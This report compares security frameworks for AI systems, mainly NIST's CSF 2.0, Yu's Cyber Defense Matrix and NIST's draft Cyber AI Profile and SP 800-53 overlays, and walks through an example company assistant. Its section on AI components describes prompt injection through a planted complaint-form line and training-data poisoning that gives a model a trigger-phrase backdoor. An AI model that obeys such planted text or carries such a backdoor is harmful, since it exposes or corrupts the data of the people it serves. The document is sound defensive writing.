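# Security frameworks for AI systems compared: the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Defense Matrix and other taxonomies of AI security assets

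## What a security framework contains, and what AI adds to the things to be protected

A cybersecurity framework is a published scheme that helps an organisation decide which of its computers, data and accounts to protect, how to protect them, and who is responsible for doing so. Governments and companies in many countries use them, some because a law or contract requires it and many by choice. One of the best known is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Version 2.0 came out in February 2024.

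An AI system adds new things to protect, including a model that learned its behaviour from data, text that steers the model, and sometimes software agents with their own accounts. Several groups have written frameworks for these parts. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft written for NIST by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies CSF 2.0 to AI. *The AI Defense Matrix*, by the security specialists Zeltser and Yu, sets AI-specific assets against the CSF's functions. Both works take their vocabulary from ordinary cybersecurity.

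### A laptop with customer records

An *asset* is anything a company must protect. If a sales employee carries a laptop that holds a file of customer records, the assets include the laptop, the file, the employee's login account and arguably the company's reputation. NIST's online glossary gives nine definitions of *asset* from different publications. One covers anything of value to a person or organisation. Others list hardware and software alongside people, trademarks and reputation, and one, from an overview of blockchain technology, covers anything that can be transferred. Two companies using different definitions could therefore produce quite different asset inventories.

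A *control* is a specific technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a large catalogue of controls. It defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that the people who need it can get it.

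For the laptop, the obvious control is disk encryption. Safeguard 3.6 from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit organisation, covers this and lists Windows BitLocker and Apple FileVault as suitable products. To check compliance using the CIS method, the company divides the number of approved devices with properly configured encryption by the total number of approved devices. With 180 compliant laptops out of 200, it scores 90 percent.

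An *outcome* is a result that the company wants, however it is achieved. One outcome in CSF 2.0 (NIST, 2024) is that the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data are protected. Encryption stops a thief who steals a laptop from reading its files, but the company still loses the files unless it has a backup, so this outcome needs at least two controls.

An *owner* is the person, team or company responsible for an asset or a control. An asset and the control that protects it may have different owners. For example, the head of sales might be responsible for the customer file while the IT department is responsible for encrypting it. CIS asks companies to record the owner of the data in their data management process. NIST does not specify who the owner should be in CSF 2.0, noting that the individual responsible for an action will vary between organisations.

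### The six functions of CSF 2.0

NIST divides the outcomes in CSF 2.0 into six functions, the functions into 22 categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories.

| Function | Meaning | Categories | Subcategories | For the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk. | 6 | 31 | Management decides whether customer records may sit on laptops at all. |
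| Identify | The organisation understands its assets, its suppliers and the risks that come with them. | 3 | 21 | IT keeps an inventory that includes the laptop and the file. |
| Protect | The organisation uses safeguards to manage those risks. | 5 | 22 | IT encrypts the disk. |
| Detect | The organisation finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises. | 2 | 11 | Monitoring software flags a login from an unexpected country. |
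| Respond | The organisation acts on an incident once it has detected one. | 4 | 13 | IT blocks the laptop's access, and the company notifies its customers. |
| Recover | The organisation restores the assets and operations that the incident affected. | 2 | 8 | IT copies the file from a backup to a new machine. |

The branch that matters most for the laptop runs from Protect to a category named Data Security, which has four subcategories: data at rest, data in transit across a network, data in use by a running program, and backups. The tree has no level below the subcategories, and NIST says that the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform". For the actions, it relies on separate online mappings, the Informative References, which connect subcategories to SP 800-53 and other catalogues. These matches are rarely one to one. A subcategory may need many SP 800-53 controls, while a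 broad policy requirement may partly satisfy many subcategories.

NIST adds that neither the size nor the order of the framework's branches indicates their importance. Govern is the largest function partly because ten of its subcategories concern suppliers. An organisation governs, identifies, protects and detects continuously, and keeps its response and recovery plans ready for when it needs them, so the functions are not a sequence of steps.

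CSF 2.0 already applies to AI in principle, since NIST wrote it for all of an organisation's information technology and names AI systems in it. An organisation adapts the framework by writing a profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now and those it is aiming for. A Community Profile sets a shared baseline for a sector, technology or type of threat, and the Cyber AI Profile is one of these.

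### The Cyber Defense Matrix

The CSF's functions, such as "protect", name actions but not the things they act on. Sounil Yu devised the Cyber Defense Matrix to add those things. As chief security scientist at Bank of America, he met security start-ups and had to decide whether the bank needed their products. Yu (2022) recalls in *Cyber Defense Matrix* that the bank and the start-ups had no common way to describe the needs or the products. The matrix dates to February 2016, according to slides by Yu (2023), when he presented it at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event.

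The columns are the CSF's five original functions, without Govern, which arrived only with version 2.0. The rows are five asset classes:

- Devices: laptops, phones, servers and network hardware, together with their operating systems.
- Networks: the connections and protocols that carry traffic. A router counts as a device, and the path through it as a network.
- Applications: software that the organisation writes or maintains itself.
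- Data: information in storage, in transit or in use.
- Users: the people who use all of the above, and their identities.

Each of the 25 cells pairs one function with one class. The cell where Protect meets Applications, for example, holds the measures and products that protect an organisation's own software. Yu assigns each product to one cell, chosen by what the product secures. A web application firewall, which filters malicious requests to a website, runs on the network but belongs under Applications and Protect. An ordinary firewall configured to block nothing still belongs under Networks and Protect, because its core function has not changed.

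Yu separates the columns using the military phrase "left of boom", meaning before a successful attack. Identify and Protect fall to the left, and Detect, Respond and Recover fall to the right. Suppose an attacker breaks into the laptop through a flaw that nobody knew about. Finding the intruder is Detect, and expelling the intruder is Respond. Finding the flaw is still Identify, and repairing it is still Protect, because the repair prevents the next break-in but does nothing about the current one.

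The rows group assets more by how defenders protect them than by what they are. A bought program such as Adobe Acrobat counts as part of the device, since all a company can do about a flaw in it is install the maker's patch on each machine. A program the company wrote itself is different because the company can change the source code. People can still reasonably classify the same measure differently. CIS, which also tags its safeguards by asset class and function, puts encryption on laptops under Devices and encryption on servers under Data. Yu's rule seems to put both under Data.

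Yu added the classes because the previous version of the framework, CSF 1.1, never made clear what an asset was. Yu's *Feedback for NIST CSF 2.0* (2023), submitted to the agency during the revision, sets out the gaps. CSF 1.1 spoke of "systems, people, assets, data, and capabilities", as if the other items on the list were not assets. Under Identify it called for inventories of devices, software and network connections, but it mentioned data only when ranking priorities and users only when assigning security roles. Under Respond and Recover, Yu observes in his book, it named no particular type of asset. An organisation that followed the text closely could leave whole classes of asset undefended without noticing, whereas filling in a grid would show the gaps as empty cells.

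Yu asked NIST to make the asset classes the basis of version 2.0 and to drop its plan for a Govern function, because he saw governance as a process that runs through all the others. NIST added Govern and kept functions as the only top-level division. But some of his narrower complaints no longer apply. Version 2.0 has a subcategory for data inventories, and it no longer lists vulnerability scanning under Detect, which Yu thought was the wrong place for it.

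Two other points in Yu's book are relevant to AI. He suggests ownership as a possible third dimension of the grid, because an organisation also depends on assets that belong to others, such as a supplier's cloud servers, a customer's browser or an employee's own phone. He also concedes that the matrix starts from an inventory, so it assumes that the asset already exists. Measures that make a product secure while engineers are still building it do not fit naturally into any cell.

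### Outcomes, controls, attacks and assets

A security framework can list outcomes, controls, assets or attacks, and the number of entries in one kind of list cannot be meaningfully compared with the number in another. CSF 2.0 lists outcomes. SP 800-53 lists controls, about 1,000 of them in 20 families according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). The rows of the Cyber Defense Matrix list assets. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, lists attacks, described as the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems.

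These lists help catch different mistakes. A company that works only from a list of controls will encrypt its laptops and consider them protected. A list of attacks might include the theft of an unlocked laptop, whose data encryption doesn't protect. But a list of attacks doesn't include an inventory of the company's laptops, and a laptop that the IT department doesn't know about will be neither encrypted nor locked.

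In October 2023, Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted frameworks another way. Their work was aimed at developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and considered risks well beyond security. A *functional* approach, as in the CSF, names the essential categories of activity and ties them to outcomes. A *lifecycle* approach assigns activities to the phases of building and running a system, so it has a place for build-time measures, which Yu's grid does not. A *threat-based* approach starts from what attackers do.

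According to the paper, functional frameworks make it hard to set priorities or check which threats they cover, lifecycle frameworks can miss activities that cut across every phase, and threat-based frameworks ignore harms that involve no adversary. The paper recommended using all three, starting with the functional approach, which then had the most detailed material. It also found no AI counterpart to the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, and NIST has since begun work on versions of those controls for AI. None of the three approaches sorts by asset, which would first require identifying the parts of an AI system.

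### The parts of an AI system

Megas and colleagues name five kinds of component: models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. Zeltser and Yu go into more detail. To see where these components fit, suppose the company with the laptop now builds an assistant that answers staff questions about customers and can update customer records.

The first part is the *training data*, the text and other material from which a model learns. Training produces the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Many companies rent a model from a provider over the internet, and the provider keeps both the weights and the training data. Zeltser and Yu therefore list protecting the weights for a company that runs its own model, and evaluating the provider for one that rents.

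A model runs on a *platform*, which consists of specialised processors and the software that loads the model and serves its answers. Loading a model is a risk because some model file formats can carry executable code, so a file from an untrusted source can take over the server. *Orchestration* software assembles the model's input and passes its output on. The input includes the *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, for instance to answer only questions about customers. The user's question, called the user prompt, comes after it.

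The model did not learn the company's customer records in training, so the assistant looks them up in a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents that an AI system searches at run time for material to add to the model's input. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the input next to the question, without changing the model's weights. Some assistants also keep a *memory*, notes from earlier sessions that are added to later inputs. Traffic between the assistant, outside models and other software may pass through a *gateway*, where the company can inspect or block it.

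Text that enters the model's input from any of these places can carry an attack. *Prompt injection* is input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the system prompt, the question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and nothing in that format reliably separates instructions from material to read. The attacker can type the text directly or leave it where the system will pick it up. For example, an attacker could submit a complaint form with a line telling any AI that reads it to export the customer list. An employee who later asks for a summary of complaints would set off the attack without knowing it.

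*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data or stored content to change how a model behaves. An attacker who adds examples to the training data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase, while its other behavior stays normal. Such a flaw is part of the model, and Megas and colleagues warn that vulnerabilities inherent in a model or its training data can be hard to mitigate even after they are found. Poisoning a retrieval store or a memory requires no access to training. It can also overlap with prompt injection, since a planted false document may contain instructions. Zeltser and Yu point out that replacing the model does not remove a poisoned memory.

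The assistant's power to update records makes it an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. It needs *credentials*, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to other software. An agent can use large numbers of short-lived credentials across many services, and it may hand a task, with some of its permissions, to another agent. Zeltser and Yu therefore count keys, permission scopes and chains of delegation as part of an agent's identity. The permissions limit the damage when an injection succeeds. If the assistant's credentials only let it read records, the line in the complaint form can at worst expose them, but if it can also write, the same line can change or delete them.

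## NIST's Cyber AI Profile: the general framework applied to AI

None of the 106 outcomes in CSF 2.0 mentions a model, a prompt or an agent. NIST is addressing this with a Community Profile instead of a new framework. A Community Profile keeps the CSF's outcomes unchanged and adds notes on what they mean for one sector or technology.

Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme, which their notes supplement, and using the notes is voluntary. The company whose assistant answers staff questions and updates customer records, for example, would compare its present practice with the notes, outcome by outcome, and choose the results it wants. It would then use the gap between its practice and those results to plan work and ask for money. It could also give the notes to its suppliers to show what it expects from them.

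The Profile applies to any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples include large language models, search engines, recommendation systems and software that balances demand on a power grid.

### Drafts, comments and a new name

NIST opened the project in February 2025 with a concept paper and held a public workshop that April. Three working sessions followed in August and September. Megas and colleagues, two of them from NIST and seven from MITRE, published a draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

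NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which the agency wrote for the first of three further working sessions, reports more than 1,400 comments on the draft. That session, on 28 April 2026, covered the draft's priority levels and the disputed phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Participants discussed AI agents and zero trust, a security approach that checks every request regardless of where it comes from, on 5 May. The last session, on 12 May, covered the format, which is a problem because the draft's tables fill 72 printed pages.

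The December 2025 draft of the Cyber AI Profile seems to be the latest. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page linked to no newer text and listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST labelled the text an initial preliminary draft, a stage before the first full public draft, and warned that it could change significantly. Its glossary has a heading but no entries.

The "SI" in the page's title stands for Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported on 29 September that President Trump had made this the federal government's preferred term for AI. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their reports, policy documents and correspondence, but does not require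 them to alter historical documents. NIST has accordingly changed the project page, including its descriptions of sessions held months before the order, but not the December draft. The next draft will presumably use the new name.

Only the name has changed so far. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* reproduces the definition, under which SI means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition, which could be wider or narrower. The new term is likely to confuse readers, because people in the field normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses humans in every domain, whereas on NIST's page it covers chatbots and everyday pattern detection.

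### Secure, Defend and Thwart

Megas and colleagues sort their notes into three focus areas:

- Secure concerns the protection of an organisation's AI systems, including their supply chains and the data and infrastructure behind them.
- Defend concerns AI as a security tool, for instance to sift alerts or to suggest the next step during an attack.
- Thwart concerns attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails or to let agents run several phases of a break-in.

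For the company with the assistant, protecting the assistant falls under Secure, buying an AI product that spots unusual logins falls under Defend, and teaching staff to doubt a familiar voice on the phone falls under Thwart.

The areas overlap. An AI product that watches logins is itself an AI system, and an attacker may try to mislead it or steal its credentials. The Defend notes therefore cover both how to use AI for defence and how to protect that AI. They include some of the most specific advice on protecting AI, which an organisation that reads only the Secure notes will miss.

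### How a row is built

Each of the 106 subcategories has one table row, and each row has five columns. The code at its start gives the function, the category and a number, so PR.DS-11 is an outcome under Protect, in the category Data Security. This one concerns backups:

| Column | Content for PR.DS-11 |
|---|---|
| CSF Core | The CSF's outcome, unchanged: the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of its data. |
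| General Considerations | No AI-specific note. Two SP 800-53 controls on backup and alternate storage. |
| Secure | Priority 2. Keep tested backups of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files. |
| Defend | Priority 3. The same advice, word for word. |
| Thwart | Priority 3. "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." |

The Secure note adds a risk that a backup administrator might well overlook. If an attacker poisons the training data, a backup of the current dataset contains the poisoned data too, so the company needs a copy that it knows to be clean and a model version that it has already tested. Identical advice in this row has priority 2 under Secure and 3 under Defend, with no explanation.

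Most cells end with references to other publications, including MITRE ATLAS and the numbered controls of Databricks, a data and AI company. Many Thwart cells, however, have only a placeholder where the AI references should go. The SP 800-53 controls come unchanged from NIST's existing crosswalk, a table that matches CSF subcategories with controls, so a company that looks up the controls for its assistant finds the same ones it would find for any server. NIST is separately writing control overlays, which are selections from SP 800-53 tailored to particular kinds of AI system.

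Megas and colleagues present the notes as examples, not as an exhaustive list. Defend cells may also include "opportunities", which are ways AI could help achieve the outcome.

### The asset-management rows

In the Asset Management category (from page 36 of the draft), an organisation identifies what it has to protect. The category has seven subcategories (the numbering skips 06). Each cell in the table below starts with a number showing the proposed priority. Under Thwart, all seven entries rely on standard practices.

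| Subcategory | Outcome | Secure | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-01 | Hardware inventory | 3. Standard practices. | 2. List the specialised processors that run defensive AI. |
| ID.AM-02 | Inventory of software, services and systems | 2. Standard practices. Embedded AI can be hard to spot. | 2. List models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. |
| ID.AM-03 | Map of network traffic | 1. Sort traffic into four groups. | 2. Map the paths of training data and of requests to models. |
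| ID.AM-04 | Inventory of suppliers' services | 2. Standard practices. | 3. List AI defence services that suppliers provide. |
| ID.AM-05 | Ranking of assets by importance | 2. New classifications needed. | 3. Rank models and the services that run them. |
| ID.AM-07 | Inventory of data and its metadata | 1. Record provenance and new kinds of metadata. | 1. Know where data sits and what protection it needs. |
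| ID.AM-08 | Management over the life cycle | 1. Maintain data quality throughout. | 3. Standard practices. |

Hardware is the simplest case. A server that runs a model has a serial number and a location like any other server, and the Cyber AI Profile's Secure focus area does not call for listing it differently.

The profile's advice on network traffic is new. A company should sort traffic by what started it: people inside the company, ordinary automated processes such as scheduled jobs, AI tools inside the company, or anything outside it. According to DE.CM-01, a Detect row, logging AI traffic separately lets an investigator quickly tell whether a person or an AI system set off an incident.

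This sorting works only if the AI system has its own account. If the assistant queries the customer database with an employee's login, its requests look like the employee's. Under Protect (PR.AA-01), Megas and colleagues write that AI systems may need their own identities and credentials so that the organisation can trace their actions. They give both outcomes priority 1 but do not connect them. They also acknowledge that external traffic is hard to divide into human and automated. An agent that a supplier runs on its own servers would presumably fall into that external group, where the scheme is least useful. They still see value in watching traffic around dataset sources and model registries, the stores from which companies download models, because a supply chain attack may show up there.

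The row on ranking assets, ID.AM-05, gives the least guidance of the four rows with new Secure advice. Megas and colleagues write that AI systems will need new classifications, because resources such as training datasets shape how a system behaves and how it can fail, but they propose none. The closest thing to a usable rule is in a different function, in the general note on data in use (PR.DS-10). It says that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach while running. Under that rule, the company's assistant has the same classification as the customer records, even if anyone can rent the model inside it.

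Under ID.AM-07, companies should record the provenance of their data, meaning where each dataset came from and who has changed it since. This helps security because an unexplained modification may be a sign of poisoning, and because data from outside brings uncertainty that a company cannot remove by securing its own storage. Data also carries obligations, such as the terms of consent under which it was collected. Megas and colleagues add that the metadata needs to cover transformations made during training. Training software often transforms data in memory, for instance by adding altered copies of the examples, and then discards the result, so an inventory of stored files would not show what the model actually learned from.

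ID.AM-08 extends the concern with data to a system's whole life cycle. An AI system may make automated decisions or produce data that is used to train another model, so the effects of one bad batch of data can spread well beyond where it entered.

The central row, however, is the software inventory, ID.AM-02. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues ask for inventories that include AI models, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. This is the most useful sentence in the category for a security team that has never inventoried an AI system. Under Secure, the focus area for protecting AI systems in general, they write that standard practices apply. Read literally, the guidance includes a specific instruction to list the agents that guard the company's network, but no such instruction for the assistant that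 edits its customer records.

Even a good inventory that covers models as software and keys as credentials may miss some AI. In its rationale for the Secure entry, the Cyber AI Profile says that AI inside other systems is not always easy to find, especially in third-party products. This difficulty is peculiar to AI, although the entry's label means that there are no such difficulties. The Profile makes a similar point about AI inside existing systems in a general note in the same row.

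The Secure column names AI assets elsewhere, such as in the backup row, but the profile allows an organisation to take one focus area at a time. A company that began with Secure, as most would, could finish its asset inventory without listing a single model, key or agent. It would not list its prompts either, because no column of the seven rows mentions them, although Megas and colleagues count prompts among the components of an AI system in their introduction.

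### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Megas and colleagues use this phrase where they identified no considerations unique to AI and judge the organisation's existing programme sufficient. Under Secure they use it for more than half of the subcategories:

| Function | Subcategories | Secure entries with the phrase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Identify | 21 | 10 | 48% |
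| Protect | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| Detect | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Respond | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Recover | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Total | 106 | 57 | 54% |

Nine of the 57 entries also give a reason, typically that an outcome matters more with AI but the method stays the same. The count omits two borderline entries under Detect. On monitoring outside service providers (DE.CM-06), the profile reaches the same conclusion in other words. On monitoring hardware and software (DE.CM-09), it applies the phrase only to AI activity that a person started, and calls for new monitoring of what AI does by itself.

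NIST defended the idea behind the phrase in its April essay, arguing that AI often changes nothing material about a security practice. It gave the example that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. NIST also chose the phrase because stakeholders had consistently said they did not want a separate cybersecurity regime for AI, and the phrase signals that the Profile builds on what they already do.

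The commenters, whom NIST does not name, objected to the phrase for two reasons. Some found it ambiguous because organisations may already have their own "standard cybersecurity practices", which in regulated industries may include safety and quality rules. A reader could therefore take the phrase for an additional or even conflicting requirement. Others thought it was wrong, arguing that large language models bring risks beyond those that standard controls cover, including prompt attacks, the theft or extraction of weights, tainted training data, and behaviour that shifts as the model runs. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for areas such as agents' privileges, system activity logs, and the tests that a restored system must pass.

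NIST's example is sound for the row it concerns. Encrypting model weights protects them if the disk is stolen, just as it protects customer records. The framework applies easily here because encryption treats the weights like any other file. It is harder to apply to what a model does with its contents.

Under outcome RS.MI-02, an organisation eradicates an incident. With ordinary malware, the team deletes the malicious program and closes the hole it came through. But if an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the assistant's training data, deleting the attacker's account and patching the server leaves the backdoor in the weights. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues' note on RS.MI-02 has the organisation deal with poisoned training data as a root cause. In a Secure entry on resilience (PR.IR-03), they warn that earlier versions of a model may share its flaw, which makes a sound replacement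 hard to build. But for RS.MI-02 under Secure, they write that standard practices apply.

Data leakage is another example, and here the Profile does include a Secure note (PR.DS-10). The note compares two services that fetch information for users. One sends precise queries to an ordinary database, so its developers can tightly control what comes back. The other searches by meaning, as a retrieval store does, which makes it much harder to control what the user sees. The commenters wanted the Profile to point out this kind of difference throughout.

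The commenters are right about some rows and NIST about others. Locking a server room or notifying a customer doesn't require AI-specific guidance. But the preliminary draft uses the same four words for those rows as for rows that cover poisoned models, so a reader can't tell whether NIST examined a row closely or had not yet got to it.

NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This removes the ambiguity about whose practices count as standard but changes the substance less. NIST considered a definition under which organisations should still make sure that their safeguards cover AI components, their integrations, and the channels through which they produce output and take action, and commenters had asked for similar language. The agency preferred a shorter definition, under which the existing programme is sufficient for AI systems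 "within the context of acceptable risk". The new phrase therefore sounds more modest than the old one but commits NIST to nearly the same claim. Unless NIST also revises ID.AM-02, the statement that no AI-specific considerations were identified would appear beside a cell that lists models, keys and agents.

### Why NIST wants to drop the priority levels

Every entry in the three focus areas has a proposed priority. Level 1 ("high") marks outcomes that an organisation should typically address first, given its resources, and Level 2 ("moderate") marks those to address next. Level 3 ("foundational") covers outcomes that are generally important but less urgent, though Megas and colleagues say this does not mean low priority. They describe the priorities as subjective, based on observation and expert judgement.

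Under Secure, 23 subcategories have level 1, 33 have level 2 and 50 have level 3. Of the 50 entries at level 3, 47 include the disputed phrase that standard practices apply, compared with only 10 of the 56 at levels 1 and 2. In effect, the levels measure how much AI changes an outcome, not how much the outcome matters. Authenticating users (PR.AA-03) and keeping software patched (PR.PS-02) are both at level 3, though few security teams would make either their lowest priority.

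Commenters found the levels unclear. They asked for different terms, for an additional level, for the method behind the assignments, and for an explanation of why one subcategory could have three different priorities. NIST set out four options in April:

1. Keep three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for prerequisites.
3. Replace the levels with a scale showing how far the AI-specific considerations depart from traditional ones.
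4. Drop priorities altogether, which is the option that NIST prefers.

NIST's main argument against a ranking is that the profile's audience is too broad. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and answer to different regulators, so no single ranking suits them all. An organisation may also use the Cyber AI Profile alongside a profile for its own sector, and if their rankings disagree, it has to find a way to reconcile them. Organisations may do this differently and lose the common language that profiles exist to provide. NIST adds that AI changes fast enough to make any ranking outdated, and that two of its earlier technology profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, have no ranking.

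Another reason it gives is that security teams use documents like this to justify their budgets, so the Profile would weaken a team's case for funding an outcome at the lowest level. That level's name, "Foundational", adds to the problem, since in plain English a foundation is what one builds first.

In December, Megas and colleagues wrote that Community Profiles exist to prioritise outcomes in a specific context, but by April NIST was describing prioritisation as optional. Dropping the levels would leave a small firm with one security employee and 106 outcomes to consider without a suggested order of work. The loss may be modest under Secure, because a reader could recover most of the ranking by picking out the entries with an AI-specific note. Option 3 would have kept that information and labelled it accurately. NIST gave no specific reason for rejecting that option, and it has published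 no later draft, so its April preference is its latest stated position.

### Who answers for an AI system

The category Roles, Responsibilities, and Authorities (GV.RR) has four subcategories. Under Secure, the Cyber AI Profile adds nothing to standard practice on leaders' accountability (GV.RR-01) or adequate resources (GV.RR-03), though it includes a general note that the people who manage AI systems should have enough authority, budget and training.

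The important row is GV.RR-02, on establishing and enforcing roles. According to its general note, a human is responsible for the actions of an AI system. Under the Secure note, the organisation must decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. Suppose a planted instruction makes a company's AI assistant delete customer records. The head of sales owns the records, the IT department runs the server, a development team wrote the system prompt, and an outside provider trained the model. Megas and colleagues require the company to have decided beforehand who is accountable, but give no criterion for deciding. CSF 2.0 does not name owners either.

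The priorities in this row are odd. Deciding who is accountable for autonomous systems is at level 3 under Secure, and is one of only three entries at that level with any AI-specific text. Assigning responsibility for AI-driven actions such as automated blocking is at level 1 under Defend. Yet an agent that edits customer records can also do damage if nobody is in charge of it, just as one that blocks network traffic can.

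The Cyber AI Profile gives the row on human resources (GV.RR-04) level 1 under Secure. Organisations should define and document the roles and skills needed to manage AI systems, and include them in hiring and training. Staff should know how a model reaches its decisions, when it is likely to be wrong and what to do then. Knowing how a model decides will be hard, since the draft notes elsewhere that AI behaviour is opaque and difficult to predict. Knowing what to do when it fails is more realistic. For the assistant, staff might only need a number to call and a person with the authority to switch it off.

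Responsibility between companies falls under a separate category, on the supply chain. For the roles of suppliers, customers and partners (GV.SC-02), the general note recommends an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. Such a list would identify the model's supplier but would not settle whether the supplier or the company is responsible for what the assistant does with the model. The Secure entry again refers to standard practice on that question.

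## Control catalogues extended to AI: the NIST overlays and the ISO standards

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) cites the SP 800-53 controls unchanged, while a second NIST project adapts them for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have also published joint standards on managing AI and on the threats to it.

### What an overlay does to a catalogue

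One outcome in CSF 2.0 (ID.RA-01) is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. The matching control in SP 800-53, RA-05, is much more specific and sets out steps that an auditor can check individually. The organisation must scan its systems and applications, analyse the results, fix real vulnerabilities within a set time, and share what it learns with the people who run similar systems.

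Each catalogue entry has a requirement, often with blanks, called parameters, for details such as how often to scan. A discussion then explains the requirement, for organisations to use as needed. Many controls also have enhancements, which are optional additions numbered in brackets, so SC-07(10) is the tenth enhancement of SC-07. Organisations do not apply the whole catalogue, and a companion publication, SP 800-53B, selects separate baselines of controls for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm.

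An overlay customises these entries for one kind of system. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation by two of the project's leaders, lists ways to do this: adding controls to a baseline, modifying or removing them, and filling in parameters. An overlay can also add guidance for implementing a control. For example, if a hospital must scan its servers "at an organisation-defined frequency", an overlay for hospitals could replace those words with "every week" and explain which medical devices a scan might disrupt.

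NIST explains on its project pages that organisations may use as much or as little of the AI overlays as they like. US government contractors may lose that choice. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that US procurement rules already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and that NIST guidance has a history of becoming contract terms.

### Five use cases and no draft yet

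NIST proposed the overlays in an August 2025 concept paper with five use cases. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline that assigns the use cases to four reports and the overview and method to a fifth, IR 8605.

| Use case | What it covers | Planned report |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Models that forecast or classify, for instance to screen job applicants | IR 8605A |
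| Adapting and using generative AI | Models that produce text or images, for instance to summarise documents for staff | IR 8605B |
| Developing AI | Controls for the companies that build models | IR 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent | An agent that plans and acts with little supervision | IR 8605D |
| Using several AI agents | Agents that coordinate their actions | IR 8605D |

The company with the customer assistant would need IR 8605B, because the assistant answers questions from a retrieval store, and IR 8605D, because it also updates records. NIST expects organisations to combine overlays.

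The project is running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the first two drafts to April–June 2026 and the final versions to 2027, if resources allow. Since 20 October 2026, the project page has used the government's new name for AI in its title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It links to the concept paper and the outline but not to any draft report.

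In the outline, the drafters start from the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI and look for SP 800-53 controls that counter each one. They then separate the controls an organisation should already have from the rest, and tailor controls from both groups to the use case. They assume that a breach of the AI system would do serious but not severe harm, and that the organisation has already implemented the baseline controls for that level of harm. A company with a weaker security programme would therefore have a lot of work to do before the overlay became useful. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

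For predictive AI, the drafters use two examples. In one, a model reads sensor data to predict when machines will fail and orders repairs. In the other, a model scans CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed, so an attacker can reach it by submitting an application. Both examples cover models that the organisation runs itself and models that a cloud provider hosts. In both, the organisation updates the model with the results, such as which repairs were needed or which hires succeeded.

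### Two controls for predictive AI

The outline works through eleven controls. RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one where the drafters fill in a parameter.

| Part of RA-05 | In SP 800-53 | In the overlay outline |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Scan systems and hosted applications for vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| Timing | "organization-defined frequency and/or randomly in accordance with organization-defined process" | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
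| Discussion | Covers patch levels, open ports and badly configured traffic rules, among other things | Adds machine learning frameworks, fast-changing software libraries, computing resources that come and go, and model artefacts |

The pipeline is the chain of software that prepares data and trains the model. "Model artefacts" is a loose term for the files that training produces, which would include the weights. The new timing matters because a team that retrains its CV model every month changes the system every month, even if it installs no new software. A scanning schedule tied to software releases would miss those changes. But the overlay leaves the last of the three triggers for the organisation to define, so it sets a minimum without saying how often to scan in between.

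It is less clear what a scan would find. Scanners mostly compare software versions and settings with lists of known flaws, which works for frameworks and libraries. But no comparable list exists for the flaws that a particular set of weights acquired in training, and NIST advises organisations only to consider how to adapt their tools.

The second control, SC-07(10), protects the training data and the model. In SP 800-53 it requires organisations to prevent the exfiltration of information (its unauthorised removal from the system) and to test for exfiltration at a frequency they choose. The original discussion is mostly about network traffic and suggests measures such as watching for infected machines that contact an attacker's server, or disconnecting unneeded external connections.

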